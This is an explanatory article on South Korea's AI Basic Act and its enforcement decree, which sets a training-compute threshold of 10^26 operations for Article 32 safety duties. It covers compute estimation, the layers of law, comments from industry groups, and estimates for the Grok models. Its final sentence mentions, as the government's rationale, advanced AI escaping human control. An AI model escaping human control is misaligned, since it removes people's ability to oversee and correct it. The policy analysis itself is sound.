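# South Korea's training-compute threshold for AI safety duties

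## Training compute and the layers of Korean AI law

The Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Many English texts call it the AI Basic Act, which is closer to the Korean title, according to the translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

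Much of the Act promotes the Korean AI industry through research support, training data, data centres and help for start-ups. A few articles put duties on "AI business operators", the Act's term for firms that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. One of these is Article 32, whose safety duties apply only to AI trained with a very large amount of computation, which the government has set at 10^26 floating-point operations. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the detailed rules and enforces them.

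### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations. The computer runs text or images through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. Cumulative training compute is the total number of operations used from the start of training to the end, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

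The Korean threshold is a total of 10^26 operations used in training. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, states this correctly, but several English accounts describe the threshold as a speed. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an otherwise careful guide for privacy professionals, gives it as 10^26 operations "per second". Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, does the same, and a footnote defines FLOPs as a measure of a processor's speed. An English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "per second" in the body but gives a total in the annex. The error is easy to make because "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second.

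A modern AI chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations per second. If the threshold is a rate of 10^26 operations per second, a developer would need about 100 billion such chips running at once to reach it, and the rule would never apply to anyone. If the threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips running at full speed would reach it in about 116 days.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

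Nobody counts the operations one by one. The first common method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. When the computer runs a token through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The formula ignores some smaller calculations, including one that grows with the length of the text the model handles at a time.

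A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 floating-point operations to train, somewhat above the Korean threshold.

The formula needs an adjustment for the many recent models that use a mixture-of-experts design. These models divide much of their network into parts ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Parameters that a token doesn't use add no computation for that token, so the formula counts only the active ones. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether it reaches the threshold. If the invented model had the same 1 trillion parameters but used only 100 billion for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold.

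Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation further. The model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating an answer needs no backward pass and takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so the factor of 6 applies only to the tokens the model then learns from.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

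Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If a developer runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The same cluster would cross 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days.

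The utilisation figure in this calculation is uncertain. The total would be 5.2 × 10^25 at 30 per cent utilisation and 8.6 × 10^25 at 50 per cent. Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers. Using the wrong figure from the data sheet would put the estimate out by a factor of two.

Korea's draft safety guidelines cover both kinds of estimate. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the law firm Baker Botts' account of the September 2025 drafts, lists theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs among the approaches in the guidelines. A developer can use any of these, but outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer has published about the model's size, data or chips, which is often very little for the largest commercial models.

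### Why legislators use compute

A legislature that wants extra duties for the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before the public starts using them. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it even before training starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained, and their results vary with the tester's skill. Compute also roughly tracks capability, since a model trained with more compute usually performs better than one trained with less on similar data and with similar methods.

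Training compute also tracks cost. The 20,000 chips in the example run for a total of 48 million chip-hours, which would cost $96 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff and failed experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and most start-ups without a special exemption. In the week the Act took effect, The Korea Herald described cumulative training computation as a technical test that would bring only a very limited set of advanced models under the safety requirements.

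Training compute is only an indirect measure of the risk a model poses. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model over time. A small model built for a dangerous purpose falls far below the threshold, which also doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering questions, however much this improves the answers. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants lighter rules, lists "blunt regulatory triggers" among the Act's structural flaws, and a single number for all models is blunt. It is easier to defend as a first filter than as the whole test, and the Korean government uses it as a filter, alongside two further conditions on the state of the technology and the risk of widespread harm.

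### Act, decree, notice and guideline

Korean AI law has four layers, each more detailed than the one above it. All four address the compute rule, but the number 10^26 does not appear in the Act.

| Layer | Who issues it | Binding? | Its part in the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | Creates the safety duties in Article 32 |
| Enforcement decree | The President; the ministry drafts it | Yes | Sets the threshold of 10^26 and the two further conditions |
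| Notice | The Minister of Science and ICT | Yes | Lays down how firms carry out the duties |
| Guideline | The ministry | No | Offers methods, examples and forms |

The Assembly can change the Act only by passing an amendment, and the list of enactments at the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes amending laws of October 2025 and January 2026. But the Assembly left the compute threshold to the decree, so the government can raise or lower it without a parliamentary vote. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026 to accompany an amendment of the Act, with changes on matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups.

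The minister alone issues a notice (in Korean, *gosi*), but it binds firms when the Act delegates a matter to it. Article 32(3) delegates the methods of carrying out the safety duties to a notice, according to *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission from BSA, a trade association of software companies. The notice was still a draft when BSA sent its comments on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. But the ministry had already released guidelines on advanced AI safety, which the US International Trade Administration lists in *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Firms therefore had optional guidance before the binding rule, and BSA complained that the draft notice left unclear how the two would fit together.

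The decree is legally binding, since Article 32 has no threshold without it. The ministry intends the guidelines to shape practice, but they are not binding, as Baker Botts also says, and a firm that departs from one does not break the law by that fact alone. Foreign readers can easily misjudge which texts bind. Eichen describes the decree and the guidelines together as "interpretive rather than legally binding", which is true only of the guidelines.

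### Three sets of duties

The Act's main duties for firms cover transparency (Article 31), safety (Article 32) and high-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35). These duties differ in what triggers them and which firms must comply. The guidelines divide AI business operators into two categories, and a firm can belong to both. Developers build or significantly modify AI, while "AI-using business operators" (Eichen's translation) offer products or services based on someone else's AI.

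The transparency duties are the ones most firms will face. They apply to generative AI (systems that produce text, sound, images or video), and some also apply to high-impact AI. A firm that offers such a service must tell users in advance that it runs on AI, and it must label what a generative system produces. For ordinary outputs, the label may be a watermark or other machine-readable mark if the firm also gives users a readable notice once. Deepfakes (synthetic sound, images or video that people could take for real) always need a notice that a person can perceive. These duties do not depend on training compute, and according to Eichen they fall solely on the firm that deals with the user.

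The safety duties in Article 32 apply to what the ministry and the Korean press call "high-performance AI". Other English texts say "frontier AI", and the International Trade Administration uses "large-scale advanced AI". Firms must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the AI's whole life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. These duties fall first on the developer that trained the model, but a firm that later modifies it substantially can become subject to them.

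High-impact AI is defined by its use. CSET's translation of the law defines it as AI systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of ten listed areas. These include energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, and decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending. The government can add other areas by decree. Firms with such systems must run a risk management plan, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, have a human supervise the system, and document all of this. Cooley notes that they must also make an effort to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put the AI into a product.

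Under the guidelines, a firm whose system is covered by the list then assesses whether that system could have a significant effect, which depends largely on how people are involved in the decision. Eichen explains that a system generally falls outside the category if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision, but more likely falls inside if the reviewer merely approves the output. A firm in doubt can ask the ministry for confirmation.

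High-performance AI and high-impact AI have separate legal tests, though they are easy to confuse. Their names are similar, and the decree's conditions for high-performance AI include a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights, which is nearly the wording the Act uses to define high-impact AI. A bank's loan-scoring model might take 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the threshold, and still be high-impact AI if it decides applications without serious human review. A general model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold as a writing assistant meets the compute threshold, and is high-performance AI if it also meets the two further conditions. It is not high-impact AI, because helping people to write is not on the Act's list of high-impact uses.

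Lee observes that a single system could belong to both categories and be subject to both sets of requirements. This would happen if the bank replaced its small model with the large one and let it decide the loans. The model's developer would have the safety duties under Article 32, while the developer and the bank would divide the high-impact duties according to the stage each controls. The bank might also become subject to the safety duties, since Eichen lists integration with a high-impact system as an example of a substantial modification.

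## How the enforcement decree settled on 10^26

### A test without a number

Article 32(1) puts the Act's safety duties on firms whose AI systems took at least a certain amount of computation to train, but the National Assembly did not set the amount. In its comments on the draft decree, CCIA (2025), a Washington trade association for computer and communications companies, translates the article as covering systems whose cumulative computation for learning "is at least the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree".

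The Assembly thus chose training compute as the measure and left the threshold to the government. The ministry could propose a number so high that no model would reach it, or one low enough to cover a university laboratory. It could not replace training compute with another measure, such as a score on a capability test, because the Act names compute and a decree cannot amend an Act. Some critics later asked the ministry to make this replacement.

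It is unclear how the compute test entered the Act. The law consolidates 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the test may have come from one of them, or legislators may have added it while merging the texts. They could have taken the idea from the European Union, which had put a threshold of 10^25 into its AI Act a few months before the Assembly voted in December 2024, or from an American executive order, which by then had used 10^26 as a reporting threshold for more than a year. They wrote neither number into the Act, so the government had to choose a threshold before January 2026.

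### From the September draft to the January decree

The ministry presented its draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that sets national AI policy, on 8 September 2025. By then the ministry had held more than 70 rounds of consultation with companies, academics, civic groups and other ministries, as lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko report in Chambers (2025). Article 23(1) of the draft applied the safety duties to AI systems with a cumulative training compute of "not less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations". Systems also had to meet criteria that the minister would publish in a notice, taking into account the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. The ministry therefore chose the figure before the public could read any draft, and if it considered a higher or lower one, it did so during the earlier consultations.

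Nine days later the ministry released two draft notices and five draft guidelines, summarised in the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025). The draft notice on safety supplied the criteria that Article 23(1) had left open. A system had to use state-of-the-art AI technology and be capable of broad and material effects on human life, safety and fundamental rights. The notice limited "risk" to technically foreseeable harms to fundamental rights or public safety. The draft guidelines covered when a developer should measure cumulative compute, which parts of the work to include in the total, and how to calculate it.

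A system had to meet all three conditions at once, which was easy to miss in press accounts. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* lists systems with a certain level of training data and advanced technology "as well as" systems that could significantly affect life or rights. This reads like two separate groups, and it mentions training data where the draft specifies computation. The draft notice requires the conditions on the state of the technology and the risk of harm to be met in addition to the compute figure, as quoted in the software association BSA's comment on the draft decree, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025).

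Under the September design, the minister could have acted alone to tighten or relax the two further conditions by notice, without a new decree. CCIA wanted the ministry to move the conditions into the decree so that firms could find the whole definition in one place, but its proposed wording would only have required the minister to set them out in the notice.

The formal comment period opened on 12 November 2025 and ran for 40 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The November text of Article 23 kept both the figure and the structure. In its summary, the Ministry of Science and ICT put the threshold at 10^26 operations or more and explained that the test also considers technical progress and risk when a system reaches that level.

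Between the September and November drafts, the ministry rewrote other articles but made no comparable change to the compute article. For example, the September draft of Article 22(2) let a firm label AI output with a mark that only machines can read. The November draft required a firm that chose such a mark to also give at least one notice that people could perceive. BSA printed the two versions side by side and asked the ministry to restore the earlier one.

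Comments closed on 22 December. Two days later, the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The safety duties had been among the main subjects of the comments, and the ministry refused requests to suspend the Act's obligations. It accepted comments on the decree, notices and guidelines through another channel until 21 January 2026, but late comments could do little to change the decree because the President signed it that day as Presidential Decree No. 36053 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

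The decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, with the figure still at 10^26 and the two further conditions alongside it. Comments from 2025 that mention Article 23 refer to the drafts, and the final decree may number the provision differently. The changes MLex lists for the July 2026 revision do not concern the compute figure.

### The ministry's reasons

The Ministry of Science and ICT gave two reasons for the number in the press release that opened the comment period: regulatory trends abroad, with the American 10^26 as its example, and advances in AI technology. An annex lists the thresholds set by the European Union (10^25) and California (10^26). The release contains no estimate of how many models would reach 10^26 and no argument that models become dangerous at about that size, so the ministry appears to have borrowed the number rather than derived it.

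The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so precedent alone could not settle the choice. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needs about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10^25. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, reaching the European threshold would cost about $14 million, and reaching the Korean one about $139 million. Many more companies can afford a $14 million training run, so the choice of threshold largely decided whether the rule would apply to a handful of developers or a much wider group.

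The release does not explain why the ministry preferred the American figure. It describes an approach that favours promotion over regulation and imposes only the minimum necessary requirements, which is consistent with choosing the higher number. The shared figure also lets a developer that sells in both California and Korea work with one threshold, provided that both governments count operations the same way.

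The American precedent was less settled than the ministry's reference to it suggests. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025. California's governor signed the state's law at the end of September, three weeks after the ministry published its first draft, so the ministry could cite a statute by November but not in that draft.

Technical progress can be a reason for either a higher or a lower threshold. As chips become cheaper and developers buy more of them, more models exceed any fixed threshold, so a government that wants to cover only the few most advanced models should set it high. But more efficient training makes the models below a fixed threshold more capable, which is a reason to set it low or plan to lower it. The ministry did not say which development it had in mind. Its choice of the higher foreign figure is consistent with a concern about covering too many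 models.

Min (2025), a privacy adviser, judges the September draft more harshly in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. He counts the compute threshold among several choices that leave the law "largely symbolic", arguing that very few models will ever meet it because it is ten times the European figure. The word "ever" is doubtful, since a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. His claim was more accurate for the Act's early period. On the day the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported the government's view that no Korean model met the standard.

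Min and the ministry largely agree on the facts. The ministry says openly that it wanted as little regulation as the Act allowed, and Min objects to that policy. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials nevertheless called the safety duties for high-performance AI a world first. That claim is odd because the ministry defended the rule's compute threshold by pointing to other countries.

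### What the commenters asked for

ITIF, CCIA and BSA all objected to using compute as a test because they thought any compute figure would misjudge risk. None of them asked for 10^25 or 10^27 instead of 10^26. Min, however, thought 10^26 was too high.

ITIF made the fullest case against a compute threshold, arguing that compute measures the resources that go into a model, not what happens when people use it. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that captures large language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) can change a model's behaviour a great deal without adding much to its total compute. ITIF also expected faster chips and more efficient algorithms to make any threshold obsolete.

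The last of these points combines two kinds of technical progress that call for opposite changes to the threshold, a higher number as faster chips make training cheaper and a lower one as algorithms become more efficient. No single adjustment can do both, which if anything strengthens ITIF's conclusion.

ITIF asked the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32, which only the Assembly can do. It also asked that the AI Safety Research Institute, a state body under the Act, evaluate systems after their release by testing those in high-impact sectors, tracking failures and publishing its findings. CCIA and BSA asked the ministry to abandon compute thresholds in the decree, but the ministry could hardly have done so, because Article 32(1) requires the decree to set one.

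CCIA called the duties themselves "not onerous" and in line with what the industry already does voluntarily, but it objected to how the threshold determined who would have to carry them out. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models Korea would regulate, but which used too little compute to qualify. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, for which the usual formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the Korean threshold and a third of the European one, so adopting the European threshold would not have covered the model either. However, CCIA's comparison is incomplete because it did not name a model above 10^26 that DeepSeek-V3 equals.

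CCIA used the same example to argue that a threshold that falls mainly on American companies and spares Korean and Chinese competitors could conflict with Korea's commitments under the World Trade Organization and its free trade agreement with the United States. The rule does not mention nationality, and a Korean firm that trained a model with 10^26 operations would face the same test. CCIA's argument therefore depends on the rule's effects, which change as soon as a developer from another country trains at that scale. ITIF also complained of unequal treatment under Article 36, which requires large foreign firms to appoint a representative in Korea, but not under the compute threshold.

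BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, argued that training compute does not directly correlate with the risk a model poses. It also warned that the government would have to keep updating the threshold, and that the uncertainty would disrupt investment and technical decisions, especially at smaller companies. The concern about smaller companies is not very convincing at the level the ministry chose. A company that can't spend about $139 million on chips for one model has little reason to follow small changes in the threshold, though it might care about the rules for modifying someone else's large model.

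BSA and CCIA made a more technical objection that deserves more weight. The Act refers to AI systems, while developers train models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that combines one or more models with other software. BSA gave the example of a single language model that companies build into hundreds of systems, including a translation tool, a chatbot and a program that writes code. CCIA argued that if the duties attach to each system, firms may have to assess the same model many times, and it becomes unclear whether the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for running the system. CCIA wanted the rule to cover only base models and exclude fine-tuned versions.

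Replacing "systems" with "models" would be sensible, but the decree was an awkward place to do it, because CCIA's proposed text also changes words that the decree quotes from Article 32(1), which only the Assembly can alter. The proposal keeps the figure of 10^26 and requires the minister to review it periodically with industry experts, so CCIA could accept the figure if a compute threshold had to stay.

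Korean companies were more concerned with other parts of the law. The unnamed industry sources who spoke to ZDNet Korea in January complained about who is responsible when someone removes a watermark, about the status of firms that use another company's model through an API, and about having to read a decree, a notice and a guideline to find out what applies to them. Two of them also questioned the safety test. One said that a model above 10^26 is not necessarily dangerous to society and that the government also needed other criteria. The other did not know how the government would judge risk, and thought it rash to call a model dangerous because it makes good deepfakes. This source warned that companies might lose the will to develop such models without clear criteria.

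Civic groups also took part in the ministry's consultations. The November press release acknowledges their contribution but does not attribute any view on the compute figure to them or to any other group.

### High compute and high risk

The industry sources' objection that high compute does not necessarily mean high risk is true but incomplete. Compute affects risk through capability, but it is only a rough measure of capability. The harm a capable model does also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with which safeguards. A weather-prediction model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might never endanger anyone.

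BSA's statement that there is no direct correlation between compute and risk is stronger than it needs to be. Models trained with very little compute generally cannot carry out a complicated cyberattack, so they pose little risk of that kind. ITIF, citing researchers at Stanford University, made the more modest claim that compute does not reliably predict capabilities or risks. That claim is easier to defend, but it is compatible with using compute to decide which models to examine first.

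The ministry's answer relies on that use. It told ZDNet Korea that the compute figure is one device for responding in advance to risks that may emerge, and not an absolute standard for identifying high-performance AI. The form of the test bears this out in part:

safety duties apply = compute of at least 10^26 **and** state-of-the-art technology **and** risk of widespread, significant harm

A large weather model meets the compute threshold but is excluded because it poses no such risk. The ministry's answer therefore addresses the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. BSA wrote that regulation by compute treats every heavily trained model as high-impact, but in the same section of its comment it quoted the two conditions that prevent this.

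The answer does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, for which the compute figure is still an absolute standard. All three conditions must hold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside Article 32 however advanced or risky it is. The ministry cannot use the other two conditions to cover such a model, because they can only exclude models. It would have to lower the threshold or persuade the Assembly to change the Act.

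Suppose, for example, that developers release 100 models, 10 of which pose a serious risk. Twelve models exceed the compute threshold, including 7 of the dangerous ones. A perfect risk assessment of the models above the threshold would exempt the 5 harmless ones from the duties, but it would miss the 3 dangerous models below the threshold. Now suppose that a threshold ten times lower would cover 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The assessment would then have to exempt 31 harmless models, but it would miss only 1 dangerous model.

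If compute is only a first screen, as the ministry maintains, the threshold should be lower than 10^26. A first screen should include too many models rather than too few, because the later conditions can remove a model that was wrongly included but can't restore one that was wrongly left out. The argument for the higher number has to rest on the work that the later assessment requires. Lawyers and engineers must study each additional model above the line, and officials must check their work. A firm safely below 10^26 avoids all of this and knows before training begins that the duties won't apply.

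Those costs depend on how clearly the government defines the later conditions, which is why the second industry source's complaint matters. Phrases such as "state-of-the-art" and "broad and material" leave much to judgement. BSA proposed a simple procedure for developers to show, through test results and technical documents, that a model carries no risk of widespread, serious harm. The draft decree already let firms ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counted as high-impact AI, with a reply due within 30 days, or 60 if the ministry extended the period. A similar procedure for Article 32 would make the risk condition easier to apply and a lower compute threshold less burdensome.

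The separate rules for high-impact AI may cover some models that the threshold misses, such as a small model that sorts job applications or helps run a power station. They still leave a gap for general abilities. A model trained with 10^25 operations that could help people break into computer networks would fall outside Article 32, and the high-impact rules would cover it only if somebody used it in one of the fields they list.

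ITIF's proposal for testing after release would cover part of this gap. Such tests could catch problems that laboratory tests miss, since a model may behave differently in a hospital or a school. But they would begin when people were already using the system, and ITIF wanted to concentrate them in high-impact sectors, where the Act already has rules. Article 32 obliges a developer to manage risks over the whole life of a system, including before release, so tests after release could add to that duty but could not replace it.

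CCIA's preferred alternative, an assessment of each system's capabilities, comes closer to what the ministry wants to know, but CCIA did not say which capabilities should count, who would test for them or what result would trigger the duties. When the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea noted that nobody had yet proposed a criterion to replace the compute figure. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, told the outlet that the government also considered the Act incomplete. He compared it to a vehicle that sets off with its doors still open, and said the government would make up for the shortcomings as it drove.

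## The decree's three conditions applied to foreign frontier models

### The wording of the test

The final test still combines the threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a technology condition and a risk condition. The developer must have built the AI, and must operate it, with the most advanced AI technology, and the AI must carry a risk of broad and grave effects on human life, bodily safety and fundamental rights. BSA (2026) gives this wording in its comments on the draft safety notice and attributes all three conditions to the decree. If BSA is right, the minister cannot change the technology and risk conditions by notice, although the September 2025 draft would have allowed it.

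Summaries of the test often leave parts out. ZDNet Korea's report on the ministry's 21 January announcement mentioned broad and grave effects on fundamental rights but omitted life and bodily safety. BSA lists all three conditions, but a page later it writes that AI trained beyond 10^26 counts as covered.

Only the compute condition has a number. "Most advanced" could mean the single best model in the world, the best few, or any model built with current methods. The wording BSA quotes contains no benchmark, ranking or date, and Eichen's fairly detailed account of the guidelines adds no criteria.

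The decree sets no date for judging whether a model's technology meets this condition, which can affect how long the model is covered. The American company xAI released its model Grok 3 in February 2025 and replaced it with Grok 4 that July. If a developer has to judge the technology when training ends, Grok 3 could meet the condition for as long as anyone uses it. If the developer has to judge it continuously, Grok 3 stops meeting the condition once newer models overtake it. The Korean phrase covers both building and operating the AI, which somewhat supports the continuous reading. That reading would keep the list of covered models short even as training runs grow, in line with the ministry's wish to regulate as little as possible. But a developer's duties could then end because a competitor released a better model, even though the older model would be no safer than before.

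The risk condition is harder to interpret, but a serious threat to any one of life, bodily safety or fundamental rights is probably enough to meet it. The Korean text joins the three with a word for "and", so a developer might argue that its AI must threaten all of them. This argument is weak because the definition of high-impact AI, as the Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun gives it, joins the three in the same way and covers hiring and loan decisions, which rarely endanger anyone's life.

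The risk condition also requires the effects to be broad, which the definition of high-impact AI does not. A diagnostic model used in one hospital could gravely affect a few hundred patients without its effects being broad enough to meet the condition. A general model with millions of users would almost automatically have broad effects, so a dispute about it would mostly concern how grave those effects are.

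The draft safety notice defines risk as the possibility that AI will infringe life, bodily safety or fundamental rights at some stage of its life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. BSA objects that this is too vague for firms that must report incidents. It points out that the fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property, and that the draft does not explain whether harm to a person's "body" has to be physical. The risk condition uses the same terms, so developers face the same doubts about whether Article 32 applies to them. For example, a popular chatbot that exposes its users' private conversations affects the constitutional right to privacy on a large scale. If that is grave enough, nearly every mass-market frontier model meets the risk condition, but far fewer do if the condition requires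 a threat to many lives.

The guidelines come closest to providing criteria, listing factors for risk assessments by developers already under Article 32. According to Eichen, these developers must consider severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. A developer could also use these factors to decide whether it has duties in the first place, but the list has no cut-off between a covered risk and an acceptable one.

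It is also unclear whether a developer should assess the AI before or after adding safeguards. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and finds in tests that the model can help people attack power grids. The company adds filters that block nearly all such requests and concludes that the remaining risk is small. If the filters count, the company escapes the duties because it has already done much of what they require, and it never has to report that work to the minister. The more sensible reading is that developers should assess the model without its safeguards, and that adding safeguards is part of compliance. A company with a commercial reason to stay outside Article 32 will probably argue for the other reading.

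### Self-assessment and the ministry's role

The developer appears to decide first whether its model meets all three conditions. Eichen reports that developers must submit documents on their safety measures to the ministry within three months of determining whether an AI meets the criteria. The deadline runs from this determination rather than from the end of training or release, which suggests that the developer makes it, though Eichen doesn't say so. A developer that decides its model poses no broad and grave risk would then have nothing to submit, and the ministry might never see its reasons.

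Firms unsure whether their AI is high-impact can ask the ministry for confirmation, but they had made only about ten requests by September 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). Eichen adds that such a confirmation is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. In September the ministry was revising its two guidelines on high-impact AI. Its internal target for publishing them was January 2027, and the latest date was mid-2027. The revision will not clarify what "most advanced" means, because that term is in Article 32.

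*AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes confirmation by a company itself or through a government body as a general feature of the Act. Reporters describe less formal help for Article 32. The Korea Herald reported that a support desk would help companies find out whether the law covers their systems, and ZDNet Korea reported that the desk's experts would advise confidentially and anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to ask about an unreleased model but harder to rely on the answer later, since the ministry has not ruled on a named model.

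A developer's own assessment applies until the ministry examines it. The ministry can then disagree, because it has powers to demand data, inspect firms and order corrections.

Eichen notes that the Act expressly covers foreign firms whose AI may affect users in Korea. The separate duty to appoint a local representative depends on revenue or daily users. OpenAI and Google met those criteria when the Act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). A smaller foreign developer might not need a representative but could still have safety duties under Article 32.

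### The statement that no model qualified

Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyung-man's office briefed reporters on the law. After the briefing, The Korea Herald reported the government's view that no existing model, "either in Korea or abroad", met the criteria for the safety duties. Kyunghyang Shinmun gave the figure of 10^26, mentioned that other conditions also applied, and wrote that, according to the government, no model in the world met this standard.

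ZDNet Korea's report on the day the Act took effect attributed to the government only the narrower view that no Korean model met the standard. That view is compatible with the claim that no model worldwide met it, but is easier to defend because Korean developers train on a smaller scale than the largest American companies. Readers can also confuse the claim about models with a separate one from the same briefing, that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI. Two independent newspapers reported the worldwide version, and a senior official soon repeated something close to it.

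That official was Ryu Je-myung, the ministry's second vice minister, who defended the law on social media after it took effect. ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* quotes him. Ryu described the safety duties as preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI, which even the leading global companies had not reached. He wrote that no superintelligent AI with a cumulative compute of about 10^26 existed yet. He added that AI was advancing so quickly that such a system could become a reality at any time, and that companies that developed such technology should have safety plans ready.

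### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Public estimates suggest otherwise, at least on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, both well above the Korean threshold. Both models came out in 2025, before the ministry made its statement.

The estimates are plausible for a company with a very large cluster. A developer with 100,000 chips, five times as many as in the earlier example, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 4.6 × 10^26 in about 133 days.

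Neither figure comes from xAI, and outside estimates can be wrong, but common mistakes would not be large enough to bring Grok 3 below the threshold. If an estimate assumed 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 30, and also used a peak speed twice as high as the right one, correcting both mistakes would reduce Grok 3's figure from 4.6 × 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^26 and Grok 4's to about 1.9 × 10^26, both still above the threshold.

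The draft safety notice could also lower the total, because it lets developers leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to the AI's performance. To bring its models down to 10^26, xAI would have to exclude about 78 per cent of Grok 3's estimated compute and 80 per cent of Grok 4's. Failed runs and abandoned experiments can use a lot of computation, but excluding that much would need an unusual explanation.

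It is therefore likely, though not certain, that at least one foreign model met the compute condition when the ministry announced that none qualified.

### Why the ministry found no model

The ministry could still be right about the law, because Article 32's duties apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations only if it also meets both the technology and risk conditions. The Korea Herald wrote of "criteria" in the plural, which may mean the ministry considered more than compute.

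Some model is always the most advanced, so the technology condition alone could explain an empty list only if every model at the frontier in January 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations and the Grok models, which had used more, had fallen behind. This is possible, since a developer with better methods can do more with less compute, but no official is reported to have made that argument. Grok 4 was only about six months old at the time.

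The risk condition offers a better defence, because the ministry could conclude that no existing model qualified if it believed none could cause broad and grave harm, regardless of Epoch's figures. Ryu's remarks are consistent with this, since he tied the duties to superintelligence. Kyunghyang Shinmun likewise explains that the government introduced the duties in case highly advanced AI escapes human control.

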